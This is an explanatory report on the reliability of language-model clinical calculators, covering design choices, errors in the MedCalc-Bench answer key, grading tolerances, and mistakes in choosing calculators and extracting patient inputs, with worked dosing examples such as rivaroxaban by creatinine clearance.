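# Reliability Requirements for Language-Model Calculators in Clinical Decision Support

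## Clinical calculators and how language models compute them

A clinical calculator is a published formula or scoring rule that turns patient data into a number or category that clinicians use in care, such as an estimate of kidney function, a risk of stroke, or a drug dose. The US National Library of Medicine describes clinical calculators as evidence-based tools for diagnosis, risk stratification (sorting patients by risk), treatment planning and prognosis. They are common in hospitals. MDCalc, a reference service started in 2005, offers more than 900 tools and says it reaches more than 80% of US clinicians. BMJ Best Practice's *Calculators* page links to over 250.

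Clinicians usually run a calculator by opening a web page, typing in the patient's values and reading off the result. Typing takes time and introduces errors. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can find the values in a free-text note, and many will also do the calculation. A language-model calculator is any system in which such a model carries out at least one step of a clinical calculation. Its reliability depends a good deal on which steps the model performs.

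### Equations, scores and doses

MedCalc-Bench, the main test set for this task, covers 55 calculators. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) divides them into equation-based and rule-based calculators. An equation-based calculator returns a value on a continuous scale. The standard example estimates how well the kidneys are filtering from the patient's age, sex, sometimes weight, and a laboratory measurement of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood.

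A rule-based calculator adds up points. The HEART Score, which emergency doctors use for chest pain, gives 0 to 2 points each for history, electrocardiogram (ECG), age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. On WikEM's *Medical calculators* page, one or two risk factors add 1 point and three or more add 2.

*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 47-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure, a normal ECG, a slightly suspicious history and troponin at more than three times the upper limit. His age earns 1 point and his troponin 2. The note also lists atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. A reader who infers high cholesterol from the drug counts three risk factors and reaches a total of 5. The paper's model did not make that inference, so it counted two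 risk factors and reached 4. Both totals fall in the score's middle band of 4 to 6, so the error might have changed nothing. If both totals had been one point lower, the same error would have moved the patient into the low-risk group.

Dose calculators can take either form, but their output is an amount of drug. Some multiply one drug's dose by a ratio to find the equivalent dose of another. Others compare an estimate of kidney function with a cut-off in the drug's label. They belong in a separate category because that amount can go straight into a prescription.

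Every calculator has a specification, the written definition that fixes its formula or scoring table, inputs, units, limits and version. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) lists several formulas in routine use that replaced older versions, including MELD 3.0 for the severity of liver disease and the race-free equations for kidney function. The instruction "Calculate the MELD" is therefore incomplete because it doesn't specify the version.

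### From the record to the dose

Six steps lead from a patient's record to a decision:

1. Choose a calculator that fits the question and the patient.
2. Extract the inputs, each with the right date and unit.
3. Apply the specification, in the right version, to those inputs.
4. Compute the result.
5. Present it, with enough of its basis for someone to check.
6. Act on it.

Take a 78-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Her doctor wants to start rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents clots, and the dose depends on her kidneys. The doctor chooses the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which estimates creatinine clearance, the volume of blood that the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute:

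creatinine clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight in kg × 0.85 if female ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

Her record gives a weight of 60 kg and a current creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL. The numerator is 62 × 60 × 0.85 = 3,162 and the denominator is 72 × 1.2 = 86.4, so her clearance is 36.6 mL/min.

The current US label for Xarelto (rivaroxaban) bases the dose in atrial fibrillation on that figure. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, as revised in March 2026, lists 20 mg once daily for a clearance above 50 mL/min and 15 mg once daily for 50 or below, both with the evening meal, so she should get 15 mg. The main trial, ROCKET AF, used the same cut-off. According to the trial design reproduced in DrugCentral, patients above 50 mL/min took 20 mg and those between 30 and 50 took 15 mg.

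With a threshold like this, the size of an error is a poor guide to its harm. If the system omits the factor for women, it gets 43.1 mL/min, which is 18% too high, but the dose is still right. If it instead uses a creatinine of 0.8 from an old admission, the clearance comes out at 54.9 and the dose at 20 mg. (For this patient, any creatinine below about 0.88 gives the higher dose.) Entering her weight in pounds, 132, as if it were kilograms gives 80.5 and again the higher dose. Plausible wrong results like these are more worrying than absurd ones. Entering creatinine in the units common in Europe, 106 µmol/L, gives 0.4 mL/min, and most clinicians would stop at that figure.

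The formula also does not specify which weight to use. The label's dosing table calls for actual weight. The version that Zhong and colleagues tested uses actual weight only when it is below the patient's ideal weight, an estimate from height and sex, and otherwise uses an adjusted weight between the two. The two rules therefore agree for patients below their ideal weight, but can give different doses for heavier patients. For a woman of the same age and creatinine who is 160 cm tall and weighs 95 kg, actual weight gives a clearance of 57.9 and a dose of 20 mg. The common adjustment (ideal weight plus 40% of the excess) gives a clearance of about 42 and a dose of 15 mg, which does not follow the label even though the Cockcroft–Gault arithmetic is correct in both cases.

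For children, the same label refers instead to the Schwartz formula, whose constant depends on how the laboratory measured creatinine. A specification has to include such details, because a system that lacks them will still apply some formula and constant.

### Three designs

In the simplest design, the model receives only the patient's note and a question. It recalls the formula from memory, picks out the values and does the arithmetic in one stretch of generated text. Zhong and colleagues object that a misremembered formula or a small arithmetic slip can make the answer wrong without showing where the error occurred. Krohn-Grimberghe saw models make small errors with logarithms and exponents, take values from the wrong admission, and recall a different version of the formula than the test used. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver* reports early results from Goodell and colleagues, who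 found that about a third of unaided ChatGPT's answers across 48 calculation tasks were wrong.

In open-book prompting, the developer adds the calculator's specification to the prompt so that the model can read the formula instead of recalling it. Krohn-Grimberghe argues that it makes little sense to ask a model to recall the formula for APACHE II, a severity score for intensive care, when no physician memorizes it. Open-book prompting raised one mid-range model's score on the test set from 52% to about 82%. The model must still read the note, do the arithmetic unless it has a code tool, and supply anything the specification omits. Krohn-Grimberghe reports forgetting to include guidance on unit conversion and noticing only when reviewing the last remaining errors.

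In tool-based calculation, the model extracts the inputs and fixed program code computes the result. This method is the closest to what clinicians already do. In *Why Are Large Language Models Bad at Medical Math?*, Goodell's group say they got the idea from watching doctors at Stanford's perioperative clinic use validated calculators to assess surgical risk.

Zhong and colleagues built a version in which a model also writes the code, once per calculator. One model finds the rule on a site such as MDCalc and writes a structured specification of it. A second model turns the specification into a Python function, which the system tests on eight past cases and repairs in up to four rounds. The function then stays fixed. For each new patient, a smaller model fills in a form with set fields and allowed units, and the function computes the result. For an 87-year-old man, the form held his sex, age,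 weight (48 kg), height (163 cm) and creatinine (1.4 mg/dL). The function compared his weight with an ideal weight of 59.6 kg, used his actual weight, and returned 25.24 mL/min. The system stores the rule, inputs and output together as a calculation trace, so a reviewer can see which step failed.

In a hybrid approach that is easy to confuse with tool-based calculation, the model writes a new program for each patient. The system in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver* works this way. Its executor holds no medical formulas, and the model translates the supplied formula into code each time. The computer then does the arithmetic exactly, but the model wrote the program and nobody has tested it before it runs. So a buyer who hears that a product "uses code" can't tell from that alone whether the code has been tested.

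| Design | Source of the formula | What does the arithmetic | What can change between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model memory | The model's training | The model | Inputs, formula and arithmetic |
| Open-book prompting | Specification in the prompt | The model | Inputs, use of the formula and arithmetic |
| New code for each patient | Specification or memory | A program the model has just written | Inputs and program |
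| Tool-based calculation | Fixed code | The same code every time | Inputs |

In all four rows the choice of calculator can vary as well, if the model makes that choice.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a few digits) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one according to a setting called temperature. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at any temperature above zero the software picks at random, weighted by these probabilities, while at zero it should always pick the most likely token. With random picks, a model given a note with two creatinine values can use today's on one run and last year's on the next.

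Setting the temperature to zero does not fully eliminate this variation. Computers store most decimals with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digit. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, whereas 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), servers process each prompt in a batch with other users' prompts, and the size of the batch can change the order of the sums. The difference usually disappears, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, it can determine which one the model picks, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes. Everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token, so a clinician's answer can depend slightly on how many other people are using the service at the time.

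Engineers can remove this source of variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes custom low-level routines that make a model's output bit-for-bit identical regardless of what else is in the batch. These routines don't prevent a slower kind of drift that the paper also describes, in which a provider may replace the model with a new version under the same name. A hospital that tested a calculator in March could be running a different one in June without having changed anything.

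Like a language model, fixed code rounds numbers, but it performs the same operations in the same order every time and doesn't sample at random. For a 78-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a serum creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL, a program that uses the Cockcroft-Gault equation will return a creatinine clearance of 36.6 mL/min every time unless someone changes the code.

Code makes a calculation repeatable, but not necessarily correct. One function in the system of Zhong and colleagues searched for "cortisone" in a drug's name before searching for "hydrocortisone". Since the longer word contains the shorter, the function treated hydrocortisone as cortisone, a weaker steroid, and returned 4.89 mg of dexamethasone where the reference answer was 6.03 mg. The same error would recur for every patient on hydrocortisone. A consistent error like this is still preferable to an occasional one, because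 a single well-chosen test exposes it and one repair fixes it for every patient. A model that errs on one run in fifty will pass a single test 98% of the time.

### What clinicians can use in 2026

Some products advertise calculators. OpenEvidence, a medical search service that is free for verified US doctors, announced support for more than 50 calculators in version 2.0, and its suggested example is a request for a CHA2DS2-VASc score (stroke risk in atrial fibrillation). Doximity, a network for medical professionals, added calculators to its chat in June (*Ask*, 2026). The clinician asks which score applies and enters the values, so a person extracts the inputs. In August, Wolters Kluwer (2026) added drug-dosing guidance for US clinicians to UpToDate Expert AI, which about 2,500 US hospitals and health systems have adopted. Users can see and change the assumptions behind a dose.

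The general AI companies have been less specific about calculators. Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare on January 11, 2026 (Kahn, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare*, 2026). It announced connections to insurance-coverage, diagnosis-code and provider databases but no dedicated calculator, though it did report testing its models on medical calculation with Python code execution turned on. The feature list in OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, a free service for verified US clinicians, doesn't include a calculator either. Clinicians can still ask either chatbot to calculate a creatinine clearance.

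Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that OpenEvidence had 703,265 monthly active users in June 2026, up from 355 in January 2024, and that 51.9% of queries were about clinical decisions. It is unknown how many of those queries were calculations. In December, OpenEvidence began offering hospitals free integration with their electronic record systems (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). This integration could let a model fetch the inputs that doctors now type. A hospital cannot learn from the OpenEvidence, Doximity or Wolters Kluwer announcements whether the model or fixed code does the arithmetic.

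## What test scores measure and how wrong answer keys distort them

Product announcements rarely describe how language-model calculators are designed, so hospitals comparing them must rely mostly on test scores. The most widely used public test is MedCalc-Bench, and scores reported for it in 2026 range from about 35% to about 87%. Differences between models and tools explain part of that range. Much of the rest comes from the answer key, whose first version had many mistakes, so a model could lose points for a correct answer.

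### How the test works

Each case in *MedCalc-Bench* pairs a patient note with a question that names a calculator, such as "What is the patient's HAS-BLED score?" (HAS-BLED estimates the risk of bleeding). The first version (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) has 1,047 test cases and 10,053 training cases. The notes are anonymized case reports from medical journals, and MDCalc lists the 55 calculators as popular.

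Paying physicians to work out all 11,100 reference answers would have been expensive, so the benchmark's creators gave most of the work to language models. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. GPT-3.5 matched notes to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the inputs, and a Python script for each calculator computed the result. The creators then reviewed the test cases by hand. This pipeline was in effect an early tool-based language-model calculator, and developers now grade newer calculators against the answers it produced.

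The grading script checks only the final answer. For equation-based calculators, it accepts anything within 5% of the reference answer, while point scores and dates must match exactly. For the 87-year-old man with a creatinine clearance of 25.238 mL/min, for example, it accepts any answer from 23.98 to 26.50. Under these rules, GPT-4 scored 50.9% in 2024 with one worked example in its prompt, a result that is now only of historical interest.

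MedCalc-Bench questions name the calculator to use, so they don't test whether a system can choose the right one. *MedCalc-Pro* (2026), which introduces a test of 2,268 cases, notes that MedCalc-Bench also has no patients who need several calculators and no nested calculations, in which one calculator depends on another. A perfect score would therefore show only that a system can find the inputs in a published case report and compute the right result from them. Hospital records are harder to read because they contain years of repeated and conflicting entries.

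### Auditing the answer key

Ye and colleagues at Stanford posted their audit of the original version in December 2025 and revised it in April 2026. The audit had three stages, so that physicians spent time only on the cases where their review was likely to matter.

In the first stage, five copies of a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search) independently checked the existing answer to each of the 1,047 test cases. Each copy saw the note, the question, the reference answer, and the inputs that GPT-4 had extracted. The team counted an answer as a likely error only if at least four of the five copies judged it wrong. This rule flagged 279 cases (26.6%) across 40 of the 55 calculators. A physician on the team picked seven of the flagged cases in his own specialty and agreed with the model each time.

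The second stage was a blind recomputation. The same model, now with a Python tool as well, received only the note and the question, so the old answer could not influence it. It could also answer "unknown". Five copies again worked on each case, and the team kept a new answer if at least four of the five answers agreed, or if three agreed and another was very close. This produced new answers for 887 cases. The new answer was within 5% of the old one in 601 cases, differed by more in 220, and was "unknown" in 66. The last two groups total 286 cases, or 27.3% of the test. There was no consensus on the other 160 cases, which are probably the hardest and may well contain more mistakes.

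In the third stage, three physicians recomputed 50 cases, usually without seeing either answer. They agreed with the new answer in 37 cases (74%) and with the old one in 10 (20%). The team drew these cases from a list ranked by how far the old and new answers diverged, so the 20% describes the most disputed part of the answer key and is a poor estimate for the whole key. The comparison was also fairly lenient because, for most point scores, an answer within one point of the physician's counted as agreement.

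Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the reference answers are likely wrong or impossible to compute. But the 27% is the share of answers on which a model disagreed with the key, and the physicians sided with the key in some of those cases. If they had rejected all 286 flagged answers at the same rate as the 50 (four in five), about 229 would be wrong, or 22% of the test, which is still a very high error rate for an answer key. The less disputed cases might lower that figure, and the 160 unresolved ones might raise it. The first two stages gave nearly identical results, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because both relied on the same model and would share its errors. Only one physician looked at each case.

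### What the mistakes look like

One of the notes describes a man with diabetes and severe acidosis. His sodium is 136, his chloride 101 and his bicarbonate 5 mmol/L, so his anion gap (sodium minus chloride minus bicarbonate) is 30, which is very high and fits his condition. The question asks for the gap corrected for albumin, a blood protein:

corrected gap = anion gap + 2.5 × (4 − albumin in g/dL)

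The note gives no albumin. GPT-4 entered the hemoglobin value, 17.1 g/dL, as albumin, a level no living patient could have. The script then computed 30 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75, which became the reference answer. A system that noticed the missing value and abstained would lose the point.

In another case, the arithmetic is right but the calculator does not fit the patient. The question asks for sodium corrected for high blood sugar in a woman whose glucose had fallen to 33 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. The reference answer is 139.392. The sensible response is again to decline, but the original grading gives no credit for that. Ye and colleagues suggest keeping such cases and changing the reference answer to "N/A", so that they test whether a model abstains when it should. A third kind of mistake is in the scripts themselves. The script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness,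 counted one component twice.

Some disputes have no single right answer. Many notes cover weeks or months of a patient's care, and the question often doesn't specify whether to calculate the score at admission, at the worst point or at discharge. Guidelines also change. To compare opioids, clinicians convert each dose to the equivalent amount of morphine. For methadone doses above 60 mg a day, older guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a conversion factor of 12, but the current guideline uses 4.7. A patient on 70 mg a day takes the equivalent of 840 mg of morphine under the older guidance and 329 mg under the current guideline. Ye and colleagues found US states whose guidance still reflects the old schedule.

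### More than 20 faults in the scripts

Krohn-Grimberghe reviewed the code instead of the cases, comparing all 55 scripts with the original publications, MDCalc's documentation or clinical guidelines. Krohn-Grimberghe also wrote tests for each script and used language models to help with the review. The paper reports over 20 errors, grouped as faulty formulas or logic, bugs that break the program, wrong thresholds, and rounding problems.

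The most instructive error is a misspelled field name in the script for the Charlson Comorbidity Index, which estimates a patient's risk of death from their other illnesses. Liver disease should add points, but the script looked up "liver_diease", a field that did not exist, and added zero without an error message. Every patient with liver disease therefore got too low a score. In the script for APACHE II, the intensive-care severity score, a similar mismatch between two field names removed the points for chronic illness. In the script for the Child-Pugh score for liver disease, someone had swapped two digits in the molecular weight of bilirubin (548.66 instead of 584.66). This shifts converted values by about 6.5%, which changes the score only when a value is near a cut-off.

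All three are plain mistakes, but other items on the list depend on which version of a formula or table is used. Krohn-Grimberghe replaced MELD-Na with the newer MELD 3.0. A hospital should probably use the newer formula, but a script that correctly computes MELD-Na is right if the question asks for MELD-Na. The audit also changes the conversion factor for fentanyl patches from 0.13 to 2.4, citing the CDC's 2022 guideline. The correct factor also depends on which table the question assumes, although 0.13 is 18 times too small, which seems too large a gap for an outdated edition to explain.

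At least one correction is debatable. CURB-65, a score for pneumonia, gives a point for high urea. The original threshold is 7 mmol/L, or 19.6 mg/dL in US units. The script gave the point above 19 mg/dL, and the audit changed this to above 20 mg/dL. A patient at exactly 20 mg/dL is over the original threshold but gets no point under the correction. A specification that included the threshold's source and unit would settle which cutoff to use.

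In an earlier clean-up, Wang, Xia and colleagues (*From Scores to Steps*, 2025) removed 108 of about 1,050 cases for other faults after a clinical review. They dropped every case for four calculators with faulty scripts or units, one case with a wrong answer, and about 45 with negative reference answers.

When the reference answer was negative, the grading script rejected every possible answer, including the reference answer itself. The script multiplied the reference answer by 0.95 to get the lower limit of the 5% band and by 1.05 to get the upper, which puts the limits in the wrong order for a negative number. If the reference answer was −10, for example, a correct answer had to be above −9.5 and below −10.5, which is impossible. Among the four calculators, the one for the QTc interval (a measurement from the ECG) asked for answers in seconds but stored its reference answers in milliseconds,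 and the Caprini score for clotting risk gave every woman a point meant for pregnancy and related conditions.

### How the wrong answers distort scores and training

If 27% of the reference answers are wrong, a system that never makes a mistake would score about 73% on the original version of the benchmark. The highest score for that version in Krohn-Grimberghe's list of published results is 73.95%, from a model trained on the benchmark's training cases. A score well above that would be suspicious, since a model can match wrong answers only by luck or by having learned the same mistakes.

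In February 2026, Ye and colleagues measured this effect by running four leading models, with web search and code, on the 887 cases that had new answers. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original answers, and the same outputs scored 16 to 23 points higher against the corrected ones. The corrected scores may be somewhat too high, because the 887 cases exclude the 160 on which Gemini gave inconsistent answers, and because a model gets credit for sharing Gemini's tendencies.

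Developers also train models on benchmarks, where a wrong reference answer means the model is rewarded for wrong responses. To test the effect, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. In their setup, the model writes eight answers to each question, a program rewards those that match the reference answer, and training makes similar answers more likely. Both copies saw the same 4,593 training cases in the same order. The only difference was that one copy was rewarded for matching the original answers and the other for matching the recomputed ones.

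On the 50 cases that physicians had worked out, both copies started at 28%. By the end of training, the copy with the original answers averaged 38.4% and the copy with the corrected answers averaged 51.9%. The 13.5-point difference amounts to about seven cases. The 50 cases come from the most disputed part of the test, where the choice of answers matters most. Some of the gain may reflect abstention, because answering "unknown" earned a reward only under the corrected answers.

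The advantage shrank on broader tests. On all 887 cases it was 8.7 points, but the answers used for grading came from the same process as those used to train the better copy. On two later versions of MedCalc-Bench and MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, it averaged about one point. The experiment covered only one small model. It gives good evidence that wrong answers harm training, but 13.5 points is not a reliable estimate of the gain on ordinary patients.

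### Right answers from wrong methods

Even a correct answer key leaves a problem, because a system can reach an acceptable number by a wrong route. Wang and colleagues give an example from a 57-year-old man with a sodium of 127 mmol/L and a glucose of 527 mg/dL. High glucose draws water into the blood and dilutes the sodium, and the question asked for a correction with a formula that Hillier published in 1999:

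corrected sodium = measured sodium + 0.024 × (glucose − 100)

This gives 127 + 0.024 × 427 = 137.2. The model instead computed 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.4. It used the wrong coefficient and did not subtract 100 from the glucose level, but the two mistakes partly canceled out. The 5% band ran from 130.4 to 144.1, so the script marked the answer correct. The same faulty formula could be much further off for a patient with a different glucose level.

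To catch such cases, Wang and colleagues grade the formula, the extracted inputs, the arithmetic and the final answer separately, and count a case as correct only if all four are. A second language model grades the arithmetic without a reference and compares the other three parts with one. On their cleaned set of 940 cases from the original version, this method lowered GPT-4o's score from 62.7% to 43.6%.

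Some of the 19-point drop may come from the grading model's mistakes rather than hidden errors, because a case must pass four checks and one false alarm is enough to fail it. In a comparison on 46 questions, the grading model agreed with medical experts 90.2% of the time on formulas but only 78.3% on extracted inputs. The experts agreed with each other 84.8% of the time on both, so part of the disagreement comes from the task itself. Step-by-step grading is most useful for locating a fault, where a few false alarms do little harm. It requires the system to show its formula and inputs, which a calculation trace provides.

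### Why 5% is not a clinical tolerance

In the sodium example, the accepted range is 13.7 mmol/L wide, while the normal range, 135 to 145, is only about 10 wide. The script accepts both an answer at the bottom of its range, which would mean the patient has clearly low sodium, and one near the top, which would mean the patient's sodium is normal. For results close to zero, the rule is very strict. If the true value is 0.5, it allows an error of only 0.025.

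A fixed percentage tolerance can also accept errors that cross a threshold at which treatment changes. Suppose a patient with atrial fibrillation has a true creatinine clearance of 51.5 mL/min and the system reports 49.2. The script accepts the answer because the error is 4.5%, but the rivaroxaban label changes the dose at 50, so the patient would get 15 mg a day instead of 20. If a true clearance of 48.5 were reported as 50.6, the 4.3% error would also pass, and the patient would get 20 mg instead of 15.

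An accepted answer can be anywhere from 0.95 to 1.05 times the true value, so it can fall on the wrong side of 50 for any patient whose true clearance is between 50 ÷ 1.05 = 47.6 and 50 ÷ 0.95 = 52.6. Outside that range, no accepted answer changes the dose, and many rejected answers don't either. For example, the script rejects the answer of 43.1 for the 78-year-old woman whose clearance should have been 36.6, but she would still have received the right dose because both values are below 50.

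Exact matching of point scores has the same weakness. It penalizes the mistake that turned a HEART Score of 5 into a 4, within the same risk group, as heavily as one that moves a patient into the low-risk group. A test meant to inform clinical use could grade the resulting dose or risk group as well as the number. Wang and colleagues instead tightened the numerical rule, to 0.005 for answers with two decimals. The tighter rule helps expose a wrong formula, but it is far finer than the precision of a laboratory's sodium measurement, which the note gives as a whole number.

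### Current scores and their versions

MedCalc-Bench began releasing corrections in November 2025, as versions 1.1 and 1.2. A separate edition, MedCalc-Bench Verified, followed in December with its own numbering, so Verified v1.0.7 is newer than v1.2 of the original. The newer versions have 1,100 test cases. According to Ye and colleagues, v1.2 replaced about 70% of the original test cases and annotations, and the brief release notes do not explain how the new answers were produced.

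The choice of dataset version can affect a score more than the choice of model. When Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare in January 2026, it reported 61.3% for Claude Opus 4.5. Its chart notes mention extended reasoning and Python but no dataset version. Ye and colleagues tried to reproduce the results with a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which Anthropic had reported 54.4%. They got 62.6% on v1.0 and 80.5% on v1.2, and inferred that Anthropic had probably used v1.0. If so, the remaining eight-point gap may come from the prompt's wording or how the program reads the answer.

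| System | Aids | Dataset version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Python | Not stated, probably v1.0 | 61.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Ye and colleagues) | Python | v1.0 | 62.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Ye and colleagues) | Python | v1.2 | 80.5% |
| Best direct-prompting result on a Stanford leaderboard (Krohn-Grimberghe) | None | Verified | 34.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Zhong and colleagues, citing Anthropic) | Python | Verified, as of February 2026 | 86.24% |
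| Fixed code with inputs from Qwen3-8B (Zhong and colleagues) | Tested code | Verified v1.0.7 | 86.73% |

Scores are much lower without tools. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models, many of them small, on the 1,100-question version and found an average of 43.9%. The gap between this average and the bottom rows of the table reflects the combined effect of differences in models, tools and access to the formula.

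The highest score in the table dates from October 2026. Zhong and colleagues note that their lead of 0.49 points over Sonnet 4.6, or about five cases, is not statistically meaningful. Sonnet 4.6 came out in February and stronger models have followed, so the best current systems may well do better. Zhong and colleagues' system also had an advantage that a hospital could not count on. It repaired its code by comparing results with the benchmark's own training answers, so it learned the benchmark's conventions and could also have learned any remaining mistakes.

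Krohn-Grimberghe found that some mistakes remained in the Verified edition. After two models had attempted the test with the formulas supplied, 58 of the 1,100 cases were still unsolved. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 29 of them to the model and 19 to the answer key or the grading (including 10 to the APACHE II fault), and found the other 10 too ambiguous to decide. When a system gets 95% of cases right, a large share of its apparent errors may therefore be errors in the test.

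The system built by Zhong and colleagues got 13% of cases wrong, but that figure doesn't measure how often it would harm a patient. In 66 of its 146 wrong answers, the system had extracted every input correctly. Some of those 66 were real mistakes, such as confusing cortisone with hydrocortisone, while others broke the benchmark's rules on rounding, date boundaries or answer format. The benchmark's 5% tolerance may also have let through errors that would change a dose.

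## Choosing the calculator and reading its inputs from the record

The model misread at least one input in the other 80 of the 146 wrong answers from Zhong and colleagues' system. It did not have to choose a calculator, because every MedCalc-Bench question names one. Doctors are often less specific. A doctor may ask only whether a patient can take the full dose of a blood thinner, and the system then has to choose a calculator before it looks for any inputs.

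A model that chooses the wrong calculator can do the arithmetic correctly but compute the wrong quantity. Many laboratories report kidney function using the CKD-EPI equation, while the rivaroxaban label bases the dose on creatinine clearance. For the 78-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, whose creatinine is 1.2 mg/dL, both equations lead to the same dose, because the 2021 version of CKD-EPI gives about 46 and Cockcroft–Gault gives 36.6, both below the cut-off of 50. If her creatinine were 1.1, CKD-EPI would give about 51, which suggests 20 mg a day, but Cockcroft–Gault would give 39.9, which means 15 mg.

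### Vague requests

*MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 118 scenarios in which the request describes a goal but names no calculator. In one scenario, an emergency doctor treating a patient with chest pain and breathlessness wants to know how ill the patient is overall, how likely a coronary event is in the near term, whether to treat invasively or conservatively, and how likely the contrast dye is to injure the kidneys. The expected answer uses four calculators: NEWS2, the HEART Pathway, GRACE and the Mehran score.

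The model also has to find the inputs. It can query a database of nine tables, search the web, and run Python code. The database holds anonymized records from 49,419 real patients, plus synthetic records for the test scenarios.

| Model | Required calculators chosen | Required inputs found | Results correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.7% | 71.1% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 59.8% | 53.1% | 26.7% |
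| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 55.5% | 26.5% |
| GLM-4.7 (open) | 51.9% | 50.1% | 15.6% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 30.3% | 18.5% | 3.6% |
| CalcMate-30B (trained for this task) | 65.7% | 75.3% | 20.1% |

The last column counts only the calculators a model ran, and even Claude Opus 4.5 got about two in three of those wrong. Models often missed some of the calculators a request called for. Many models, especially the smaller ones, guessed the database's layout and kept guessing after their queries failed. Most also relied on memory for the scoring rules and did the arithmetic without code. GPT-5 ran Python about once in every 17 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 ran it about four times per scenario but searched the web in fewer than one scenario in ten.

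More tool use did not make the results reliable. CalcMate-30B, which Zhu and colleagues trained to search and run code, made about eight searches and ran code about eight times per scenario. It found more inputs than any other model, but only a fifth of its results were correct.

These figures probably understate what current systems can do, since the general models in the test date from 2025 or earlier. The grading also compares each model's choice with a fixed list of calculators, which GPT-5 drafted and people reviewed, but a doctor might reasonably choose others. In an older study, *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, Wan, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave two medical trainees and OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, 100 multiple-choice questions about calculator selection. The trainees scored 90% and 69%, an average of 79.5%, and o1 scored 66.0%. The o1 result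 is now out of date, but the gap between the trainees suggests that people also disagree about which calculator to use.

*MedCalc-Pro* helps separate errors in choosing a calculator from errors in reading its inputs. Of its 2,268 cases, 1,048 name a single calculator and 1,158 state a goal that needs several. The other 62 are nested, meaning one calculator's result is an input to another, as the Glasgow Coma Scale is to APACHE II. The paper's own system, using the open model gpt-oss-120b, got 80.2% of scores right when the question named the calculator and 59.5% when it described a goal. Wang and colleagues' system, which looks up a formula by matching it to the question, fell from 75.4% to 13.7% with the same model. It scored zero on the nested cases because it found no usable formula.

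When the question named the calculator, 929 of the 936 errors that *MedCalc-Pro* counts for its own system concerned inputs. When the question described a goal, 883 of 1,120 concerned finding or choosing calculators. (The paper's text calls extraction the main bottleneck in that setting, but its counts point to selection.)

So a system should not choose a calculator without telling the clinician. If the system proposes one by name and version and the clinician confirms the choice, most of the remaining risk lies in the inputs.

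### Five ways to misread a record

The same woman's record can illustrate each type of extraction error. Her doctor needs her creatinine clearance to set the dose and her CHA2DS2-VASc score to estimate her risk of stroke.

| Error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | The system uses last year's creatinine, 0.8 mg/dL, instead of the current 1.2 | Clearance of 54.9 instead of 36.6, and 20 mg instead of 15 mg |
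| Wrong unit | It reads 132 pounds as 132 kg | Clearance of 80.5, and 20 mg |
| Missed negation | It reads "no history of diabetes" as diabetes | Stroke score 1 point too high |
| Silence read as "no" | The record does not mention an earlier stroke, and the system enters "no" | Stroke score 2 points too low if she had one |
| Invented value | The record has no weight, and the system assumes 70 kg | Clearance of 42.7, and the right dose by luck |

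A wrong date is probably the hardest of these errors to catch, because the value is genuine. A creatinine of 0.8 from the wrong date is still in the record, in the right unit and within the normal range. In *Dementia-R1* (2026), a model assigned a November 2021 memory test result to April 2022, a laboratory date just below it in the note.

*EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) reports similar errors in real hospital records. The researchers connected GPT-4.1 to a daily copy of the records at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo and ran each task ten times per patient. In one task, the model had to find the weight and the creatinine closest to the start of treatment and pass them to a fixed Cockcroft–Gault program. The researchers supplied age and sex. The model succeeded for six of seven patients. Its mistakes came from searching either so long a period that the results exceeded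 the record limit or a single day that left out the relevant test. In the simpler task of finding a white blood cell count, it failed in five of the ten runs for one patient.

Models are also unreliable at checking dates. Human reviewers of *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a system that builds timelines from mental health records, found 608 date errors, with at least one in 50 of 52 notes. A model acting as judge counted a similar total, 602, but missed 169 of the 175 errors in which the system had given a medication or a personal detail a more exact date than the note supported. The error rate does not carry over to calculators, because dating every event in a history is much harder than dating one blood test, but a model checking a calculator's inputs might also miss dates that are more exact than the record supports.

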